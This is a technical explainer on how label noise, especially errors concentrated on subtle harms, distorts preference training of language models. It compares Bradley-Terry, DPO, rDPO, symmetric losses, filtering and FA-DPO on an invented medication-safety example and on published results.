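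Consider three invented answers to a question about medication. Answer A is safe but so technical that judges choose almost at random when they compare it with anything else. Answers B and C are in plain language, and B contains a subtle danger while C contains an obvious one. The right order is A, B, C. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the labels and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model look like this:

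| Comparison | Labels for the better answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 | 33 |
| A against C | 51 | 69 |
| B against C | 99 | 81 |

The majority is right for every pair, and the flip rates are 49%, 49% and 1%. But A has 102 wins, B has 148 and C has 50, so Bradley-Terry puts B first, with a score about 0.7 above A's. A language model trained on these scores would learn to prefer the subtly dangerous answer. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

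The reward model has to fit all three pairs with three scores, and the best fit puts A in the middle because B and C need a wide gap between them and A nearly ties with both. The theorem does not guarantee that A comes first, even though every flip rate is below one half, because it describes the best verdict on each pair separately.

Single scores of 3, 2 and 1 could represent the right order. The reversal comes from combining single scores with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ranking A first contradicts 99 of the 300 labels, while ranking B first contradicts 101, so counting errors would narrowly favour the right order. But the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on how well the scores match the size of each majority, and it falls when the model reverses the near-tie between A and B to fit the 99 to 1 split between B and C more closely. DPO with an unrestricted language model has the same problem.

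With 1% of labels wrong on B against C, B overtakes A once the flip rate on both of A's comparisons exceeds about 34%, well below one half. If the flip rate were the same on all three pairs, A would stay first at any rate below 50%, so the reversal comes from the difference in flip rates between pairs. The most accurate labels, those comparing B with C, contribute to the reversal, since without them the model would rank A above both.

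The same reversal can occur without any errors. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, and three people rank blue above red and red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red wins the most individual comparisons overall, so it comes first. A developer who sees only win rates can't tell whether such a result comes from mistaken judges or from people with different tastes.

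Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when one reward model learns from labels that follow different standards, using the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in Anthropic's preference data. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness labels did so in 52.4%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. By a safety standard, a helpfulness label that favours compliance with a harmful request is a flip, so this is a realistic case of content-dependent noise. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Borda count, because helpfulness labels could also have outnumbered harmlessness labels on similar content.

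A more powerful reward model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since the Borda result holds even when the model can give any answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward models can contradict pairwise majorities even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that this can still happen if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. With such limited reward functions, an answer can even score lower than another when every voter prefers it, which can't happen under the Borda count.

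Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, proving that RLHF follows pairwise majorities under assumptions they consider mild. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the result assumes that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Single labels are common in practice, but they probably don't remove the danger here, because a reward model that pools many similar sets of three answers, each with one label per pair, would still be fitted to win rates of 51%, 51% and 99%.

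A model that compares two answers directly, without scoring them separately, avoids this reversal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer could train such a model and then choose a different voting rule to combine its comparisons. Majority rule would put A first in the medication example, but it would still put the worse answer first on any pair where most labels are wrong.

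## Robust training losses under content-dependent noise

Developers who expect label noise usually keep the single scores and the voting rule but change the training loss. Some robust losses correct for an assumed flip rate, some are shaped so that random flips cancel out, and others give less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

The second case of the invented safety data is a useful test of all these losses. In that case, judges mislabelled 4.4% of the plain harms and 60% of the subtle ones. If ordinary DPO can fit the two kinds separately, it puts the safer answer 3.1 points ahead on plain harms and 0.4 points behind on subtle ones.

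### Correcting for one assumed flip rate

Let L(label) be the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label, and L(reverse) the loss if the label had named the other answer. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as only probably right:

conservative loss = (1 − ε) L(label) + ε L(reverse)

With ε at 10%, the training target is a 90% preference even where all the labels agree. Once the model passes 90%, the updates push it back. This stops a single label from making the model extremely confident, but it doesn't undo the effect of the noise. If 90% of labels on a clear case are right, ordinary DPO learns a 90% preference and conservative DPO learns an 82% one. On the invented data, the safer answer's lead shrinks to 1.9 points on plain harms, and the safer answer is still 0.3 points behind on subtle harms.

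Robust DPO, or rDPO, is the loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues built from the constant-rate formula. It subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(reverse) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The proof that this removes the bias is short. Let L_right be the ordinary loss for a label naming the better answer, and L_wrong the loss for a label naming the worse one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is right, and the bracket equals (1 − ε) L_right − ε L_wrong. With probability ε the label is flipped, and the bracket equals (1 − ε) L_wrong − ε L_right. The average of the two is

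[ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] L_right + [ ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε) ] L_wrong = (1 − 2ε) L_right

Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves L_right, the loss that clean labels would have given. This holds for any model, so with enough data, noisy and clean labels lead to the same result.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that, at a flip rate of ε, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. rDPO also strengthens every update by the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), whether the label is right or wrong, so a flipped label does more damage than it does under DPO. The method depends on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones, which is not the case for the subtle harms.

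### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the developer assumes ε but the true flip rate on an item is f. The two brackets in the proof stay the same, but their probabilities become 1 − f and f. The average is then

expected rDPO loss = [ (1 − f − ε) L_right + (f − ε) L_wrong ] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε set to the overall rate of 10%, the invented data give these weights:

| | True flip rate | Weight on L_right | Weight on L_wrong |
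|---|---|---|---|
| Rate as assumed | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Plain harms | 4.4% | 1.07 | −0.07 |
| Subtle harms | 60% | 0.375 | 0.625 |

On plain harms, the method over-corrects. Because L_wrong has a negative weight, widening the gap between the two answers always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the model's parameters, and in practice training stops at some point. The model still ranks the safer answer higher, but it may become far too confident.

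On subtle harms, the model learns a 37.5% preference for the safer answer, although 40% of the labels favour it. The safer answer now trails by 0.5 points instead of 0.4. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.5, the trained model gives the harmful answer 74% of the time, compared with 69% under ordinary DPO. The correction multiplies every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, so it strengthens wrong preferences as well as right ones.

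A higher assumed rate makes this worse. With ε at 40%, the weights on subtle harms become 0 and 1, and the model treats the harmful answer as certainly better. No single ε below one half would restore the right preference. A developer who knew f(x) for each item could use it in place of ε, and the proof would hold for each item, even where f(x) is above one half and the formula in effect reverses the label.

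### The 2026 unbiased losses

Wang and colleagues' losses, called URM for reward models and UDPO for language models, share one formula. If Δ is the score gap in favour of the labelled answer,

unbiased loss = −log[ (e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1) ], where a = ε / (1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the noisy preference probability. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had considered the same loss in 2024 and rejected it as biased, but bias has a different meaning in each paper. Unlike rDPO's loss, this one doesn't average out to the clean loss. But if ε is correct, its minimum lies at the clean preference, because only that preference, with the flips added, matches the recorded labels.

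The new loss works better when the assumed flip rate is too high. A label that contradicts the model adds at most −log a to the loss, or 2.2 when ε is 10%, so the loss has a lower limit even when the correction is too strong. Wang and colleagues prove that the model still learns the right preference if the true rate is anywhere below the assumed one. The proof relies on their assumption that the true preference is always certain. If 75% of careful judges preferred one answer and no labels were flipped, a developer who assumed a 30% flip rate would get a model that treats that preference as certain.

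The result can be extended to content-dependent noise by choosing one value of a high enough for the noisiest item. That works for clear cases if the highest flip rate is 40%. At 60%, a would have to be 1.5, and when a is above 1, the loss falls as the model moves against the labels. The model would then learn the wrong preference on the plain harms. With ε left at 10%, the loss has the same target as rDPO on subtle harms, which is a 37.5% preference for the safer answer.

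### How much the corrections help with random flips

The gain from correcting the loss varies between experiments. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness data with 40% of labels flipped. Its answers beat those of the starting model 69.8% of the time after DPO, 84.4% after rDPO and 85.6% after UDPO.

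Nishimori and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's data with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and they gave rDPO the true flip rate. But rDPO's win rate was 79.7%, almost the same as DPO's 79.6%. They used one value of β for every method, while Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for each, so tuning may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

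Theory also suggests that gains from correcting for label noise will be small. Im and Li (2025) analysed DPO and two related methods without any correction in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They assumed that the two kinds of example form well-separated clusters and that every label is equally likely to be flipped. With enough data, the model still ranked nearly all new pairs correctly at flip rates up to a little below one half. A correction therefore can't improve much if the developer only cares which answer ranks higher.

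### Symmetric losses

A symmetric loss, whose values for the two labels add up to a constant K, doesn't require an estimate of the flip rate. An example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the score gap in favour of the labelled answer and K is 1. If z is now the gap in favour of the better answer, and the flip rate on that item is f, the expected loss is

(1 − f) ℓ(z) + f ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f) ℓ(z) + fK

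The last term doesn't depend on the model, so the noise affects training only by multiplying each item's clean loss by 1 − 2f. This factor is 0.91 for the plain harms and −0.2 for the subtle ones. When it is positive, the best verdict on an item stays the same, in line with Menon and colleagues' guarantee for flip rates below one half. When it is negative, training *maximises* the clean loss, which favours the harmful answer.

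Some symmetric losses can also prevent the reversal in the medication example, where Bradley-Terry ranked the subtly dangerous answer B above the safe answer A. The flip rates of 49%, 49% and 1% give factors of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98. All are positive, and ranking the answers A, B, C with wide gaps brings the sigmoid loss close to its minimum on all three pairs at once, so this ranking is also the best overall.

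This doesn't work for every symmetric loss. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, is a straight line, so training moves each score in proportion to that answer's wins minus its losses. The differences are +4 for A, +96 for B and −100 for C, so B again ranks first. The sigmoid loss is almost straight when the scores are nearly equal, so stopping training early could also leave B ranked first.

The medication example also conflicts with a theorem in the SymPO paper. Nishimori and colleagues say that a broad class of losses, including the usual logistic loss, ranks all answers correctly whenever the majority is right on every pair. The medication example meets the theorem's conditions, but the logistic loss still ranks the answers incorrectly. The proof assumes that the verdict on each pair can be chosen independently, whereas a reward model derives all its verdicts from one score per answer.

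They also prove that if the rewards put all answers in the right order, training raises the average true reward above the starting model's. The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase, and it doesn't apply if the labels have reversed the order on subtle harms.

### What symmetric losses cost

A symmetric loss loses information about the size of a preference, as Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge. With the sigmoid loss, any majority, whether 51% or 99%, pushes the gap between the two answers' rewards wider without limit. The reward model may rank the answers correctly, but its scores don't measure how much better one is than the other, and RLHF needs that information too.

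The same property makes the error on subtle harms more extreme. Ordinary DPO stops once the gap matches the labels, but the sigmoid loss keeps widening it. With enough training, the model in the earlier example would give the harmful answer almost every time, instead of 69% of the time. The small factor of −0.2 slows this down, and training may end long before that happens.

Sigmoid losses are also harder to optimise. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so labels that strongly contradict the model have little effect. Suppose the model scores a dangerous answer five points above a safe one, and an expert labels the pair correctly. The gradient from that label is 99% of its maximum under DPO but less than 3% under the sigmoid loss, so a few expert labels may not be enough to correct a mistake the model has already learned.

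The unhinged loss avoids the flat ends but performs poorly. Nishimori and colleagues compared the losses on pairs of images of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as the better answer. Without added flips, the unhinged loss ranked 77.7% of test pairs correctly, against 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. At a 40% random flip rate, the unhinged loss ranked 61.6% correctly, the logistic loss 58.3%, the sigmoid loss 68.8%, and the ramp loss, another symmetric loss, 70.8%.

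The gains were smaller for language models. The researchers trained on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with reference answers for helpfulness.

| | Anthropic, no added flips | Anthropic, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| SymPO with the sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

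About half of SymPO's lead existed before the researchers flipped any labels. The original labels contain errors too, which may explain that part of the lead, or the loss may suit these datasets for reasons unrelated to noise.

### Discarding labels that surprise the model

The third approach uses the model's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, the developer gives it less weight, removes it, or reverses it. This can work well when errors are scattered among many correct labels, because the model learns the general pattern and the errors contradict its predictions.

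*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training the model and filtering the data. It assumes that labels are flipped at random, and the share of pairs to remove is chosen in advance. Its first theorem shows that, for a given model, the best pairs to remove are those with the highest loss. Between filtering steps, a modified loss limits the influence of labels that the model gives a low probability, and a setting, α, controls how strongly. With α at 9, a label has the most influence when the model gives it a 44% probability, and only 36% as much when that probability is close to zero.

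The modified loss is also meant to make filtering more accurate. Liang and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO separates right labels from wrong ones only when the model is already close to its final state. If 60% of judges would prefer the better answer in each pair and 30% of labels are flipped, the model's predictions must be within four percentage points of their final values. The full method also generates new answers to make up for the discarded data. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, its win rate fell by no more than 4%.

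On the invented safety data, filtering can do serious harm, for example when a model has already learned the pattern in the labels and the developer removes 100 of the 1,000 pairs to match the overall error rate.

| | Labels before filtering | Loss on each | Labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harms, right label | 860 | 0.05 | 860 |
| Plain harms, wrong label | 40 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Subtle harms, right label | 40 | 0.9 | 0 |
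| Subtle harms, wrong label | 60 | 0.5 | 40 |

The filter lowers the overall error rate from 10% to 4.4%, but it also removes every correct label on the subtle harms, which raises the error rate there from 60% to 100%.

The result depends on what the model has learned when filtering begins. Suppose the developer filters earlier, when the model has learned mostly from plain harms and already scores the safer answer one point higher on subtle ones. The 60 wrong labels on subtle harms now each have a loss of 1.3, and the 40 right ones each have a loss of 0.3. Removing the same number of pairs would now remove all 100 errors and no correct labels. Such a filter reinforces what the model already prefers, so it helps only if the model is right before filtering begins.

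### Reweighting the pairs

Dr.DPO, short for distributionally robust DPO, changes the weight of each pair gradually instead of removing it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, describe it as training against worst-case pairs, with a setting β′ that controls how far to trust each pair:

Dr.DPO loss = −β′ log( average over pairs of e^(−L/β′) )

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out that the worst-case formula gives each pair a weight proportional to e^(−L/β′), so pairs with a higher loss count less. This is the opposite of what the term "worst case" suggests. The paper adds that a correctly labeled pair can have a high loss because it is difficult.

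When β′ is 1, Dr.DPO weights each label in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. Averaged over the whole dataset, the loss then has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss. When β′ is larger and the model can fit each kind of content separately, every score gap is β′/(β′ − 1) times the gap that ordinary DPO would learn. Setting β′ to 2 doubles the gaps, so the safer answer leads by 6.1 points on plain harms and trails by 0.8 on subtle ones. Dr.DPO did well against random flips in Wang and colleagues' tests, but *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that it did worse than ordinary DPO when the flips depended on length and reached 20%.

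Other methods with "distributionally robust" in their names do train against the worst case. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, want a model to cope with users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. One of their two methods gives *more* weight to pairs with a high loss. In its simplest form, with β′ at 1, this kind of weighting halves every gap when applied to the whole dataset. The safer answer would trail by 0.2 points on subtle harms, so the model would still prefer the wrong answer, but less confidently. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use a milder version that amounts to penalising overconfidence when the preference signal is weak, but it cannot detect that a clear majority is wrong.

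### Reversing labels

Some methods go further and partly reverse suspicious labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct, trains on the labels weighted accordingly, and repeats. If it used a single flip rate for all content, it would move toward the minimum of the same loss as Wang and colleagues', with the same 37.5% preference on subtle harms. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a third possibility, that neither answer is better. It uses the gap between the model's current scores for the two answers to estimate whether a label is correct, flipped or a tie, and blends three losses to match. Allowing for ties should help with close calls. But when the model has already learned to misjudge a subtle harm, a correct label will seem more likely to be flipped than an incorrect one.

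*CompassDPO* (2026), originally called wDPO, applies this approach to safety training. It also uses the model's score gap to guide two adjustments. For a limited number of labels that conflict with the preference the model is developing, it mixes losses to reduce the labels' influence. It also reduces the effect of the highest losses, a step called winsorising, while trying to preserve what the model can learn from hard examples. The method leaves labels alone during an initial warm-up period.

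CompassDPO was more robust than DPO and several variants in tests with four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety preferences, especially when labels were deliberately flipped. These results are more relevant to safety than tests on helpfulness or film reviews. But deliberate flips may not resemble the errors of judges who repeatedly overlook the same kind of danger.

The method's limit on how many labels it can change could reduce the damage. If the method acted on the most surprising labels first and stopped at 4% of the invented data, it would affect only the 40 errors on plain harms. The effect of the warm-up is less certain, because a longer warm-up gives the model more time to learn the general pattern before any label is discounted, but also more time to learn the wrong preference on subtle harms.

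There is evidence that discarding suspicious labels can help with real data. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) used a robust loss to identify likely errors in Anthropic's preference data, and removing them improved the results of several training methods. The removed labels were therefore probably worse than the rest on average, but the filter could also have removed most of the correct labels on a rare kind of harm.

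Random flips remain a common test. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) tested robustness by flipping 20% of the labels at random. A method can pass such a test by following the majority more closely, but that is a mistake where most of the labels are wrong.

The table compares the three families on the invented data, with ordinary DPO for reference. The last column gives the safer answer's lead on subtle harms, so a negative number means the model ranks the harmful answer higher.

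| Method | What it assumes | What it preserves | Lead on subtle harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | No flips | The majority's choice on each pair, with smaller gaps if labels are flipped | −0.4 |
| Conservative DPO | One flip rate for all pairs | The majority's choice, with still smaller gaps | −0.3 |
| rDPO and the unbiased losses | One flip rate, below one half | The clean preference and its size if the rate is right, otherwise only the majority's choice | −0.5 |
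| Symmetric losses | A flip rate below one half on every item, which needn't be known | The majority's choice, but not the size of the preference | Falls without limit |
| Discounting, filtering or relabelling | Labels that surprise the model are mostly wrong | What the model already prefers | −0.8 with Dr.DPO at β′ = 2, and no lower limit if filtering removes all the correct labels |

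## Estimating a separate flip rate for each comparison

To correct the loss separately for each pair, a developer needs each pair's flip rate f(x). The labels alone don't determine this rate, because they reflect only the noisy preference, which depends on both the flip rate and the clean preference.

### What a 70% preference can mean

Suppose 70% of the labels on some kind of pair favour answer A. If both answers share a flip rate f, then 0.7 = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p), where p is the clean preference for A. That is one equation with two unknowns, and many combinations solve it:

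| Clean preference for A | Flip rate | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | A |
| 90% | 25% | A |
| 70% | 0% | A |
| 30% | 100% | B |
| 10% | 75% | B |
| 0% | 70% | B |

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half because replacing p with 1 − p and f with 1 − f leaves the noisy preference unchanged. Every explanation in which A is better therefore has a counterpart in which B is better, and both fit the labels equally well. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of the 70% more precise, but it would not distinguish between the two explanations.

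The equation rules out clean preferences between 30% and 70%, because a shared flip rate can't make a preference stronger. Separate flip rates for the two answers remove this limit, because a bias toward A can turn an even split into 70 to 30.

A developer could assume that the shared flip rate is below one half everywhere. This removes the bottom half of the table, but the clean preference could still be anything from 70% to 100%. The assumption also rules out the most damaging case, in which most judges miss a subtle harm.

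### When the labels determine the flip rate

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the observed data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply this definition in *Instant* to the clean preference and the flip rates together, and the table shows that together they are not identifiable. Pan and colleagues likewise write that item-level flip rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone.

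A constant flip rate is easier to estimate because it can be measured on clear cases. If careful judges would always prefer A on some pairs, and 10% of the labels on those pairs are for B, the flip rate is 10%. Statisticians call such items anchor points. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimate on the label frequencies in a group of items chosen to receive the same label as consistently as possible. Its error bound has one part that shrinks as the group grows and another that remains if the group isn't pure.

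The calculation assumes that errors don't depend on the item. In the invented safety data with errors concentrated on subtle harms, the most consistently labelled pairs are the plain harms, so the estimated flip rate would be 4.4% for every pair. Correcting the subtle harms with that rate would change the preference for the safer answer from 40% to 39%.

To estimate a different rate for each item, researchers have to add an assumption or some further information.

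In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that similar items have similar flip rates. They train a neural network to predict each item's flip probabilities and penalise it when neighbouring items with the same recorded label get very different predictions. They argue that the rates should then be uniquely determined given unlimited data. Smoothness alone can't guarantee this, because if f(x) changes gradually from item to item, so does 1 − f(x). Their method also relies on a set of examples with trustworthy labels, which it extracts from the noisy data.

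The assumption that similar comparisons have similar flip rates is doubtful for subtle harms. Two versions of an answer may differ by one digit in a dose, which makes them near neighbours in almost any representation of text. Judges could label a comparison correctly when the reassuring answer gives the right dose and incorrectly when it gives the dangerous one. The flip rate would then differ sharply between comparisons that the method treats as nearly identical.

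**Some labels are certain enough to trust.** *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) finds them by inferring the most likely clean label, rather than the clean label a judge would have given on a particular occasion. For a preference pair, the most likely clean label is the answer that most careful judges would choose. The procedure requires a known upper limit, ρ, on the flip rates. If an answer's expected share of noisy labels exceeds (1 + ρ)/2, it must be the better answer, because an answer with at most half the clean labels can gain at most a share ρ of the rest through flips, which brings it to at most (1 + ρ)/2.

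When ρ is 30%, the cut-off is 65%, so a noisy preference of 70% for A establishes that A is better. Yang and colleagues then train a network on the trusted examples to predict how often labels flip, and apply it to all the data.

The result depends on the value chosen for ρ. In the invented data, the true maximum flip rate is 60%, and setting ρ to that value puts the cut-off at 80%. The plain harms pass and the subtle ones don't, so the network would learn about errors only from the plain harms. If the developer instead set ρ to the overall error rate of 10%, the cut-off would fall to 55%. The subtle harms would then pass too, with the harmful answer recorded as the better one, and the network would learn that 40% of those labels are wrong when the true figure is 60%.

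**Each label comes with a confidence score.** Berthon and colleagues define the score as the probability that the recorded label is correct. In the example with a 70% preference, a label for A would have a score of 100% in the top row of the table and 0% in the bottom row. A correct score therefore shows which answer is better, but it may not determine the flip rate, since the score is also 100% if the clean preference is 70% and no labels flip. To determine the flip rate, Berthon and colleagues also use their classifier's estimate of the clean preference, which they update after every round of training.

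They point out that an automatic labeller already outputs such scores, and human judges can rate their own confidence. These scores should identify guesses and close calls fairly well, but they are much less likely to identify a sincere mistake, because a judge who finds an invented clinical trial convincing will be confident in the wrong label.

**The true label helped to produce the item.** *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of house numbers as an example. The number on the plate determined what the photograph looks like, so photographs of the same digit resemble one another even if people mislabel some of them. A model can use this resemblance to group the images, but it still needs some reliably labeled examples to work out which group is which digit.

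Preference pairs usually arise in the opposite order, with a model first writing two answers and their content then determining which is better. The assumption fits best when a developer deliberately produces one safe answer and one harmful one, but in that case the developer already knows the intended label.

Outside information, such as expert labels, can replace these assumptions. Pan and colleagues use clean labels on 5% of the data to estimate flip rates for the rest, but their method still requires the two flip rates on each item to add up to less than one. They tested it on single answers with simulated noise. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, a reward model with separate rates explained 80% of the variation in the clean labels, compared with 69% for one global rate.

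### Several labels on the same pair

A developer can pay for repeated labels, but nobody can easily check whether judges' errors are smooth. Li and colleagues state that three independent, informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates. A label is informative if it depends at all on the truth. The result relies on a theorem by Kruskal about inferring a hidden variable from several independent measurements.

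Two labels aren't enough to estimate the three unknowns for each kind of pair: the clean preference and the two flip rates. If the judges are interchangeable, two labels can produce two votes for A, one for each answer, or two for B. The frequencies of these outcomes add up to one, so they provide only two independent numbers. A third label adds a third independent number.

*Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves a version in which the other labels describe different properties of the item, as long as the labels are independent once the true label is known. A rating of factual accuracy might therefore help estimate errors in a safety label. But this version assumes that the flip rates don't vary with the item. A judge who overlooks a dangerous dose will also probably get both ratings wrong, which would violate the independence condition.

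Even with three labels, we can't tell whether judges err 30% of the time or err 70% of the time with the true preference reversed, because their labels would agree equally often in both cases. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that learn a reward together with a trust level for each expert, since the true ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. In that setting, the starting point of training determines which ranking the method learns. All experts begin with equal trust, so the first step follows the majority, and the method reaches the true ranking if most experts are reliable.

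The theorem also assumes that all three labels are noisy copies of the same true label. If 70% of careful judges prefer A as a matter of taste, each label is an independent draw with a 70% chance of naming A. Three such labels provide no more information than one, so every explanation in the table remains possible.

Independence is the most doubtful condition for safety data. The 60% error rate on 100 subtle harms in the invented data could arise in different ways. If every pair misleads each judge independently with a 60% chance, two judges agree 52% of the time, and the estimated flip rate will be 40% or 60%. If 60 of the pairs mislead every judge and the other 40 mislead nobody, the judges always agree, and the estimated flip rate will be zero however many labels are collected. Persuasive answers make the second pattern more likely, because every judge reads the same invented trial. Using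 judges with different training or tools would make independence more plausible than adding judges from the same pool would.

### How FA-DPO estimates flip rates

Most preference datasets have one label per pair and no expert labels. Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), works with such data by assuming that a few measurable features of a pair determine its flip rate. It estimates the flip rates and trains the language model at the same time.

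The method follows the two-stage picture described earlier, a preference followed by a possible flip. Let p be the probability that the language model, read as a DPO reward model, gives to the recorded label. The loss on that label is

FA-DPO loss = −log[ (1 − f(x)) p + f(x) (1 − p) ]

This is the negative logarithm of the noisy preference probability, with a separate flip rate for each pair. The strength of each update follows from it:

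update weight = (1 − p) × (1 − 2f) p / [ (1 − 2f) p + f ]

Under ordinary DPO the weight is just 1 − p. The extra factor changes this considerably:

| Estimated flip rate | Weight if the model gives the label 5% | Weight at 50% | Weight at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

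Even a 10% flip rate removes most of the influence of a very surprising label. At 50% the label has no effect, and above 50% the weight is negative, so training moves the model toward the rejected answer. Neither conservative DPO nor rDPO adjusts its correction to each pair in this way.

The flip rate comes from a logistic regression:

f(x) = σ( ω₀ + ω · h(x) )

Here h(x) is a list of features and ω holds a learned coefficient for each. Xu and colleagues use three kinds of feature:

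- **Length:** the average length of the two answers, and the difference between their lengths.
- **Perplexity:** the average log-probability that the language model gives to the two answers, and the difference between them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and people tend to find unpredictable text harder to read.
- **Reward margin:** the average of the two answers' DPO rewards, and the difference between them. A small difference suggests a close call.

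All the differences are absolute, so swapping the answers leaves the features unchanged. This is sensible because the order is arbitrary, but it means the features don't record which answer is longer. A judge who always picks the longer answer is right only when that answer is better, yet the length features are the same whether it is better or worse. If the two cases are equally common, an estimate based on length alone would give both a flip rate of 50%, and training would ignore the correct labels along with the wrong ones.

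Xu and colleagues start training with a warm-up period of ordinary DPO. Then, for each batch of pairs, they update the coefficients ω for several steps with the language model fixed, and then update the language model for several steps with ω fixed. The procedure makes a single pass through the data and takes about as much computation as ordinary DPO, because DPO already performs the calculations needed for the perplexity and margin features.

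In one test with 20% of labels flipped, the model ranked 97% to 99% of clean test pairs correctly with a warm-up and 77% to 85% without one.

### What the theorems take as given

Xu and colleagues prove two results about FA-DPO. First, if the flip rates are correct and none is exactly one half, the same model minimizes both the loss on noisy labels and the ordinary loss on clean labels. Second, if the language model already gives the correct clean preference for every pair, gradient descent converges quickly to the right coefficients for the flip model, provided the features aren't redundant. The proof also requires clean preferences to stay some distance away from 50%, because flips don't change an even split.

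Each theorem assumes the quantity that the other one estimates. Neither shows that training will find both when it starts with neither.

The loss has the same symmetry as the 70% example. Changing the sign of every coefficient in the logistic regression turns f(x) into 1 − f(x), and reversing every reward turns p into 1 − p. Making both changes leaves the loss on every label unchanged. Only the warm-up favours one version over the other, and it leads to the right one if ordinary DPO has learned mostly correct preferences by the time the warm-up ends.

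The small set of features helps with identifiability because all pairs with the same features must share a flip rate. Each group of such pairs therefore has uniform noise, and clear cases within the group can reveal the rate. This works if errors depend only on those features.

### Results with simulated flips

To test the method, Xu and colleagues created data with known errors. They simulated flip rates using a logistic model of the same form as their flip model, starting with random coefficients on the features listed above. They adjusted this model until the desired share of pairs had a simulated flip rate of at least 0.8, then flipped the labels on those pairs. They deliberately made FA-DPO's own flip model incomplete by letting it use only the length features to estimate the flips.

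They measured how often the trained model ranked pairs correctly in a clean test set. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of general preferences:

| Labels flipped | FA-DPO | Best other method | Plain DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 73.05% | 70.75% (ROPO) | 68.22% | 70.13% |
| 20% | 69.77% | 61.70% (rDPO) | 58.63% | 61.70% |
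| 40% | 70.77% | 54.07% (ROPO) | 51.87% | 47.67% |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, the other methods are close to guessing, and rDPO, which assumes a constant flip rate, does slightly worse than guessing. FA-DPO loses hardly any accuracy. The pattern is similar for two larger models at this flip rate. FA-DPO reached 78.87% with Llama-3.1-8B and 78.49% with Mistral-7B, while the best alternatives reached 66.59% and 64.36%.

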